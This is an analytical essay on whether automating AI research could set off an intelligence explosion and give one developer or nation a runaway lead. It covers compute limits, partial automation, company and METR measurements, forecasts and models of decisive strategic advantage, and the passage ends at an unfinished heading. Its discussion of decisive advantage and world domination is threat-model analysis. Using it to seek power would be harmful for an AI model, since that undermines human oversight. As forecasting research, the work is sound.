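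Davidson also doubts the low ceilings on the speed of progress that those figures imply. With ρ = −0.4, trillions of the best possible researchers could improve AI software only six times as fast as today's staff do. He expects they could do better by running smaller experiments, designing them more cleverly, stopping failures early and making all their code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and doubts one below 30 times, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could insist the ceiling is low.

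The industrial studies also typically compare cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment differs by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. When the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every employee were as good as the best one, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

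Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. This takes years in a factory, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that software progress relieves the compute shortage that is supposed to stop it. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, but algorithmic progress has not slowed.

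He concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion early on but could well do so later. In his view, it makes little difference whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. A thousandfold increase would give a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0, but either would be enormous. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone will deliver the equivalent of at least 100,000 times more training compute within a year. The Epoch AI essay predicts strong compute bottlenecks, yet it gives about a 15% chance of much the same outcome, which is within his range.

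### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Davidson's point about the past decade is strongest if most of the decade's progress came from new discoveries, because researchers would then have kept making them with fewer large experiments. But some of the progress may have come from applying a few old discoveries to ever more compute, which would weaken the point.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM,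 the older design that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. When they extended these trends to 2023 levels of compute, they got a total gain of about 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

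If this is right, developers with a lot of compute have benefited far more from better algorithms than small developers have. A shortage of compute would also make discoveries harder to recognise, since some might look harmful in a small test. But these results are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The LSTM trend extends about five orders of magnitude past the data. The work also stops at 2023 and leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

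The Epoch AI essay argues from this finding that forecasts of an explosion use values of r that are too high, because some of the progress attributed to research effort came from larger training runs. But some estimates of r also assume that training efficiency triples each year, and the writer's best guess is closer to a tenfold gain, which would raise r. On balance, he finds an explosion less likely than he did before, though not impossible.

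Better data may explain much of the progress instead. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a training budget of 10^19 calculations, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. A developer might be able to keep improving its data without larger training runs. But that budget is tiny by current standards, and the value of better data could depend on scale too.

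In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. Using invented numbers, he imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the newer model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. Part of that gain exists only because the newer run was larger. To exclude that part, the company should use the new algorithms to train a model with the old budget of 10^25. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the true gain is 2.5 times. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, and Davidson guesses that companies compare models made fairly close together.

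Even a modest correction matters when r is near 1. Since r depends on the growth rate of efficiency, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to roughly 0.9 to 1.4, and the lower end would no longer imply acceleration. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real figures, which they could calculate from training runs they can easily afford.

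### Cheap training runs and expensive research

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the recent growth in model capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable available, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. Outsiders had typically overestimated these figures. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

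Those statements are compatible, because the cost of training a finished model does not include all the experiments the company ran to learn how to train it. According to Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million for the whole of 2023 to almost $10 billion for just the third quarter of 2026. That includes the cost of serving customers.

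Kaplan's account gives some support to both sides. Believers in an explosion can point out that capabilities rose quickly without gigantic training runs. The same week, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress might speed up as AI does more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Sceptics can reply that the algorithms improved while research compute was growing very fast, so the record doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

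Tadepalli makes a similar point about automation so far. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once added compute is counted separately. In his view, a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. He uses the CES formula with ρ = 0 and weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, though he says the conclusion does not depend on those exact values.

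Training a finished model takes much less compute than the research behind it. An actor with few chips may therefore be able to train a model as good as the leader's if it learns the method, but it will struggle to discover the next method by itself.

### How compute is divided among rivals

The formula treats compute as a single fixed amount, but in a race each actor has its own supply. Whether a shortage prevents a runaway lead therefore depends on who automates first.

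In an illustrative case, a small company reaches full automation with 5% of the world's research compute, while a rival has 50%. The small company's research labour rises 1,000-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute and ρ = −0.2, its research becomes about 10 times faster. The rival has not reached full automation, but it has ten times the compute, and a larger staff with good AI assistants gives it ten times the labour that the small company started with. With ten times as much of both inputs, the rival works at ten times the small company's original pace, so the two now progress at about the same rate. If ρ were −0.4, the small company would speed up only 5-fold and be slower than the rival. If ρ were 0, it would speed up 32-fold and be faster.

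The small company's position gets worse when the rival automates too. With ten times the chips, the rival can run ten times as many AI researchers and give each of them as much compute for experiments as the small company does. Its research would then be up to ten times faster than the first mover's.

Suppose the first mover has 60% of the research compute and its closest rival has 15%, another invented split. On the day the leader reaches full automation, the rival steals the complete system and every method behind it. Both now have the same software, but the leader can run four times as many automated researchers and experiments. Its research would be four times as fast if no work overlapped, though duplicated effort might reduce that to about twice as fast. If the leader's software then doubled in quality every two months and the rival's every four, after a year the leader's would be 64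 times as good as at the start and the rival's 8 times. New ideas would become harder to find for the leader first, which would narrow the gap, and the rival could steal again. But each theft would equalize only the software, and the leader would still have four times the compute.

The reduction from four to two is based on a published estimate. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American AI company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times faster if both had equally capable AI. He puts the compute ratio between the two countries as a whole at about nine to one. He considers this American advantage more dependable than a research lead of a few months, which China could eliminate by copying or theft.

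National totals can mislead, however, because several competing companies divide the American share. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in one programme while the United States could not. How companies use their chips also matters. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that devotes 64% of its compute to making AI more capable. With 30 units of compute, such a company would put about 19 into this research. A company with 100 units that limited this research to 15% would put in only 15. Larsen and Dean propose a 15% cap for AI companies, and roughly estimate that imposing it from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

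Shares of compute also change over time. You found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, a company with half of its competitor's compute budget would need about two and a half years to catch up. A software-driven explosion that took only months would end before then, so the actors would have to compete with roughly the chips they had at the start. If progress took years, a leader could reinvest its income in hardware, but its rivals would also have time to buy more.

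## Is full automation a sharp line, and how close is anyone to it?

Companies are automating AI research piece by piece, and forecasters and developers disagree about how much AI must do before the work counts as automated. In the argument for an uncatchable lead, full automation is a single event, after which people no longer slow the leader's research. But progress might start to sustain its own acceleration before then, while people still do part of the research.

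### Definitions of automated research

Forethought's forecast has 30 fast-thinking AI systems replacing each human researcher, so it defines full automation by quantity and speed as well as ability. A company whose AI could do every research task, but at the same cost and speed as its staff, would fall far short of that definition.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a later milestone for research as a whole, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely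 on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A further milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, inside and outside AI research.

These choices are between whole workforces, so a company could reach SAR while still needing people for some steps. Suppose AI systems do 95% of the research fifty times as fast as the best staff and do the other 5% badly. A company forced to choose between the AI and its human staff would keep the AI, but it would still gain by hiring people for the 5%, so its research would not be fully automated in the strict sense.

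OpenAI's targets also include a role for people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision.

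Anthropic tracks its progress on a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people only supervise. Full automation would require AL5 for every task, at the standard of the best staff.

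### Thresholds in safety policies

The large AI companies also have safety policies that call for stronger precautions when AI becomes good enough at AI research. The table gives the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025.

| Company | Less demanding threshold | More demanding threshold |
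|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |
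| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | AI progress at about twice its average pace between 2018 and 2024 |

A developer could cross OpenAI's and Anthropic's more demanding thresholds just by speeding up research enough, even if people still did some of it. Google DeepMind treats acceleration and automation as separate events.

Research speed is hard to measure precisely enough for a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold gain. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true gain was more than twofold. METR read the private version and calculated a gain of 1.97 times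 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why the last tasks matter

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share f of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is

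1 / (1 − f)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the project takes ten days, which is 10 times as fast. If AI does 99 days' worth, the project takes one day, which is 100 times as fast. Automating the extra nine days multiplies the speed by ten, just as automating the first 90 did. As the automated share of the work approaches 100%, the speed-up grows without limit.

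In this version of the formula, full automation looks like a very sharp line. It looks much less sharp if the automated work takes some time too. If AI does its share s times as fast as people, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If automated work runs 30 times as fast (s = 30), automating 90% of the work makes the project 7.7 times as fast, 99% makes it 23 times as fast, and 100% makes it 30 times as fast. Automating the last 1% still matters, but it raises the speed by less than a third. Training runs and experiments take time whoever supervises them, so the real gain from removing the last human step is probably finite.

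AI companies have already run into bottlenecks in the tasks that AI has not automated. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code then became the constraint, which Anthropic called a textbook case of Amdahl's law. OpenAI likewise expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

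The formula treats the list of tasks as fixed, but a company can change that list. It could hand code review to AI, or review less code and accept more mistakes. It could also keep a human step on purpose. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A developer that insists on human approval might never reach full automation in the strict sense, even if its AI could do all the work. Approval that took minutes would hardly slow the company down, but waiting overnight for a signature on every experiment would lose much of the speed.

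### Acceleration before automation is complete

Progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the work, as long as each improvement in AI removes enough of the human work that is left. The growth equation used earlier gives a simple version of the condition. Hold the company's staff and chips fixed, and suppose that AI does a share f of the research instantly. Research labour E is then 1/(1 − f) times what the staff could supply alone. The growth rate of software quality A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so it rises only if E grows by more than this factor each time A doubles:

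2^(β/λ) = 2^(1/r)

If r is 1.2, the factor is about 1.78, so the share of work left to people has to fall by more than 44% with each doubling of software quality. A company whose staff do half the research would have to cut their share to below 28% after one doubling, 16% after two, 9% after three and 5% after four. If the last 5% could not be automated, research labour would stay at 20 times what the staff could supply alone, and progress would slow as new ideas kept getting harder to find.

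This kind of acceleration is possible even if r is below 1. With r = 0.7, the human share has to fall by about 63% per doubling, which is harder but might happen for a while. Once the company had automated every task, it could gain no more labour that way, and further growth would depend on r alone. In that case, progress would accelerate until full automation and then start to slow down.

Chan and colleagues report a similar result from a broader economic model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), which covers both software and hardware research. In that model, automation could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate, provided it advanced fast enough in both fields. An AI company can't meet this condition just by automating its own software research, because other firms design and make most of the chips. Chan and colleagues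 add that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

They nevertheless think AI companies could cross the productivity threshold that would set off an intelligence explosion before the last task is automated. They judge that the gains from automation have not reached that threshold, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

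The start of self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a better candidate for the line than full automation. The case for an uncatchable lead depends on the leader's research speeding up without more staff or chips, and this could begin while people still do a fifth of the work. By the time the leader automated the last task, it might already have gained much of its lead.

This line has drawbacks too. No particular task or system marks the day a company crosses it. Ord's objection also applies, because a few months of rising growth do not show how long the rise will last. A company could cross the line and then fall back below it if the remaining human work proved hard to automate. Full automation would remove that obstacle, although a shortage of compute could still slow the company down.

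### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, finish the research tasks its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

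Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so a 46% success rate does not mean that AI does 46% of the research. When OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of research activity in September, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better choices of task could account for some of the improvement.

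Reliable work on short tasks doesn't guarantee a finished project either. Suppose an agent must complete ten tasks in a row to finish a project, with one attempt at each. If it succeeds at each task 46% of the time and the outcomes are independent, it would finish about 0.04% of such projects. At 79%, it would finish about 9%. Real agents can retry and correct mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but they show why someone may have to keep checking the work. In its earlier study, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

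Other figures from OpenAI measure activity, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to more expensive models.

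A survey in the same study gives a rough idea of how far OpenAI is from the AI Futures Project's milestones. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. A company at the Automated Coder milestone would give up all its human software engineers to keep its agents. The answers suggest that researchers would find it harder to replace lost compute than lost colleagues.

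Staff interviewed by OpenAI complained about their agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

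### What Anthropic's figure measures

Anthropic tries to measure how much of its research effort AI performs. Its *When AI builds itself* describes staff writing code themselves until 2023, then pasting in short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 using agents that could write and edit whole files.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of progress toward automating AI R&D. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of AI R&D work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. "Led" corresponds to AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, so people still supervised the work. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

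To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so the index relies partly on Claude's judgement of what Anthropic's AI could do.

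The index weights tasks by how much time people spend on them, so it may understate the importance of brief decisions. A senior researcher might spend an hour choosing which experiment to scale up, and that choice could determine how the company uses thousands of chips for a month. The index would give that hour the same weight as an hour of routine debugging.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that share of the work took no time and the rest were unchanged, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. But AI also saves time on work that it does not lead. As an illustration, if the 26% still took no time, another 64% of the work took half as long as before, and the last 10% took just as long, the total time would fall to 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42 of the original. Staff would then be about 2.4 times as productive.

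The two companies' figures cannot show which is closer to full automation, because OpenAI's success rate covers only tasks delegated to AI, while Anthropic's index covers a sample of the company's research work, including tasks people did without AI.

### How much faster progress has become

METR tried to measure the effect on AI progress itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

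The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Different methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli disputes this attribution.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

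If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase in the pace of progress, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues, who use the same figure, stress that this is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on compute, so extra labour produces a less than proportional gain. Tadepalli gives labour a weight of 0.55, which means research labour would have to grow about 2.6-fold to make progress 1.7 times as fast. At the same weight, the illustrative 2.4-fold gain for Anthropic's staff would make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

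A company can therefore get a noticeable speed-up in research long before it automates everything. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its measurements do not show whether the present speed-up could sustain itself without more staff or chips.

### When forecasters expect full automation

METR's estimate changed one prominent set of forecasts within days. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

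Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, so they tried several other ways of estimating when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Original model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
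| Extending the growth in AI's benefit to software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The straight-line forecast of its growth in AI relies on a rate measured from the recent pace of AI progress, so it gives no direct evidence that AI will learn to choose research directions well.

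The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed to predict current conditions. When its developers also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, its forecasts moved later. They had not settled why the model was wrong, but published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. The two latest dates in the table also depend on weak measurements. Claude's own ratings partly determine Anthropic's automation levels, and employees may misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it had too few respondents and people answer such questions inaccurately.

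The same group has revised its views several times in a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%. By November they judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons use different measures, so they do not contradict one another, but they show how much a single new source of evidence can change the forecast.

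Other expectations are somewhat later or less definite. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and they say people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years. Better tests might narrow the range of expected dates, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

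### Doubts about open-ended work

Success on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to the open-ended parts of research. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems with high benchmark scores do not always make people more productive.

In AI research, agents get quick feedback on changes to training code, but finding out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing may take months and a lot of compute, and even then researchers may disagree about the result. METR's 1.9-fold estimate mostly covers well-defined tasks, so it gives little information about judging research directions.

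Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at research judgment. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. They also mention an automated system that carried a project from first idea to finished paper, which reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. A workshop paper is modest compared with designing a new generation of models, and predicting which of several ideas will work is easier than thinking of a good one.

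AI research could still speed up a lot even if AI systems remained weak at open-ended work. If such work made up a tenth of AI research and people continued to do all of it, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten, ignoring any shortage of compute. If it made up half, the limit would be a factor of two.

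## When does a lead grow instead of shrinking?

Suppose two developers follow the same path of progress, but one starts three months later. They have the same chips and methods, and each uses only its own AI. The later developer reaches every level of capability three months after the leader, so the time lag never changes. The capability gap, however, widens if progress is speeding up, holds steady if progress is constant, and narrows if progress is slowing down.

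If A(t) is the quality of the leader's software in month t, the rival's is A(t − 3), and the gap between them is the ratio

A(t) / A(t − 3)

This ratio is the factor by which the leader has improved over the past three months. It stays the same if software improves by the same percentage every month, and it rises if the percentage rises. If the leader reaches a ceiling and stops improving, the ratio falls to 1 within three months, as the rival reaches the same ceiling.

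### What a three-month lag is worth

A lag of this length is realistic. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind their American counterparts. If software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, as in the earlier calculation by Chan and colleagues, a three-month lag leaves a gap of

2^(3/4.5) ≈ 1.6

At ten times today's pace, software doubles every 0.45 months, and the same lag leaves a gap of

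2^(3/0.45) ≈ 102

| Pace of progress | Time to double | Gap from a three-month lag | Lag that would keep the gap at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4.5 months | 1.6 times | 3 months |
| Twice today's | 2.25 months | 2.5 times | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Five times | 27 days | 10 times | 18 days |
| Ten times | 2 weeks | 102 times | 9 days |

A hundredfold gap means that the rival needs about a hundred times as much compute as the leader to get the same result, not that the leader's AI is a hundred times as clever.

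The table assumes a steady pace, so its last row holds only once the leader has worked at ten times today's pace for three months. On the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculated, the leader first reaches that pace after about 17 months. Three months earlier, its pace was only about four times today's, so the gap at 17 months is about 11-fold. If progress kept accelerating, the gap would pass 100-fold about six weeks later.

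Such a gap would also be brief. If both developers are heading for the same ceiling, the rival reaches it three months after the leader, so the leader has only a few months to use its advantage, however large it becomes.

### "Any gap can only grow"

The growth equation used earlier can test the belief, which Amadori and colleagues attribute to the dominance doctrine, that any gap can only grow. If two developers have equal compute and use only their own AI, the leader's percentage growth rate exceeds the rival's by

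c · (A_L^(λ−β) − A_F^(λ−β))

where A_L is the quality of the leader's software and A_F is the follower's. If r (the returns to research effort) is above 1, the difference is positive and the gap widens. If r equals 1, both improve at the same rate and the ratio between them never changes.

If r is below 1, the difference is negative. The leader has better software but has also used up more of the easy ideas, so it improves more slowly in percentage terms. With r = 0.7 and λ = 0.6, a leader whose software is four times as good as the rival's improves at only 70% of the rival's rate. The gap then closes even if nothing leaks to the rival.

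So even two isolated developers with equal compute drift apart only as long as r stays above 1.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The difference between these two measures caused a problem for Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that gradual progress could still produce a decisive lead. He assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He argued that a 30-year technological lead over everyone else was plausibly enough for world domination during and after the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough at the faster pace. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a secretive AI project might keep one for the few years that mattered.

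In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas are a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

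Whether it can build up such a hoard depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The lead in ideas still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks sharply.

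His correction is weakest when only one company has a fully automated research workforce, because that company would get most of its new ideas from that workforce and relatively few from public research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He offered this as a judgement and gave no calculation to support it.

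Readers of the review questioned both the old argument and the correction. One asked why the power to dominate should depend on a lead in time rather than a lead in ideas. Kokotajlo conceded that it might depend on ideas, and called his model "a bit janky". If so, a shrinking time lead weakens his argument less, but the argument still requires the leader to widen its lead in ideas.

Another reader pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research. A project could then make many more discoveries before rivals learned its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shrinking time leads.

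Christiano objected to the original argument on economic grounds. He argued that companies let others use their inventions because customers pay, and the money funds more research, so a project that sold nothing would fall behind competitors that sold their inventions. Kokotajlo replied that investors could fund a secretive project for several years, and that a government could fund one through taxes. Christiano accepted that a major power might get far enough ahead of the others to win a war easily, but he remained sceptical that a single company could.

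### A model of two economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tried to work out when such forces make a lead grow. The model tracks the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between a leading economy and a following one. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two economies are level, 0.69 means a twofold gap and 4.6 means a hundredfold gap. The model's Greek letters are unrelated to those in the earlier equations.

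The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is:

dx/dt = φ + λx · x + β · min(z, h)

Here φ (phi) is a temporary head start, and the single symbol λx describes how the existing gap affects its own growth. The last term represents learning from use. An economy that runs more AI collects more data and experience, but only as far as its hardware allows, so the term uses the smaller of the deployment gap z and the hardware gap h.

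The deployment gap is how much more widely the leader uses AI:

dz/dt = ξ + ρ · x + λz · z − τ · max(z − h, 0)

Better technology encourages wider use, at a rate set by ρ. The last term holds deployment back when it outgrows the available hardware.

The hardware gap grows when the leader invests its extra income, y, in chips and data centres:

dh/dt = ψ + μ · y + λh · h

Like φ, the terms ξ and ψ represent advantages that fade. Sytsma assumes that λz and λh are negative, so leads in deployment and hardware tend to shrink if nothing else supports them. The main dispute is over the sign of λx.

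With every other term removed, the technology equation becomes dx/dt = λx · x, and its solution is

x(t) = x(0) · e^(λx · t)

In this equation, a lead grows when λx is positive and shrinks when it is negative. If λx is −0.14 a year, imitation and the spread of knowledge halve the logarithm of the lead about every five years, so a fourfold lead becomes twofold and eventually disappears. If λx is +0.5 a year, the logarithm doubles about every 17 months, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold after a little over four years.

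In the full model, a positive λx makes the gap diverge at every setting Sytsma sampled. A negative λx does not guarantee convergence, because the other loops can outweigh it. When hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if

β · ρ > λx · λz

Sytsma gives an example in which λx and λz are both −0.2, so knowledge and deployment spread quickly to the follower. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and their product (0.81) is larger than the product of λx and λz (0.04). The lead still grows, because the leader learns a lot from using its AI and its improved AI spreads quickly through its economy. When hardware is scarce, reinvested income can have a similar effect, because the richer economy builds more data centres, runs more AI and learns more from it.

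### The estimate for a sole possessor

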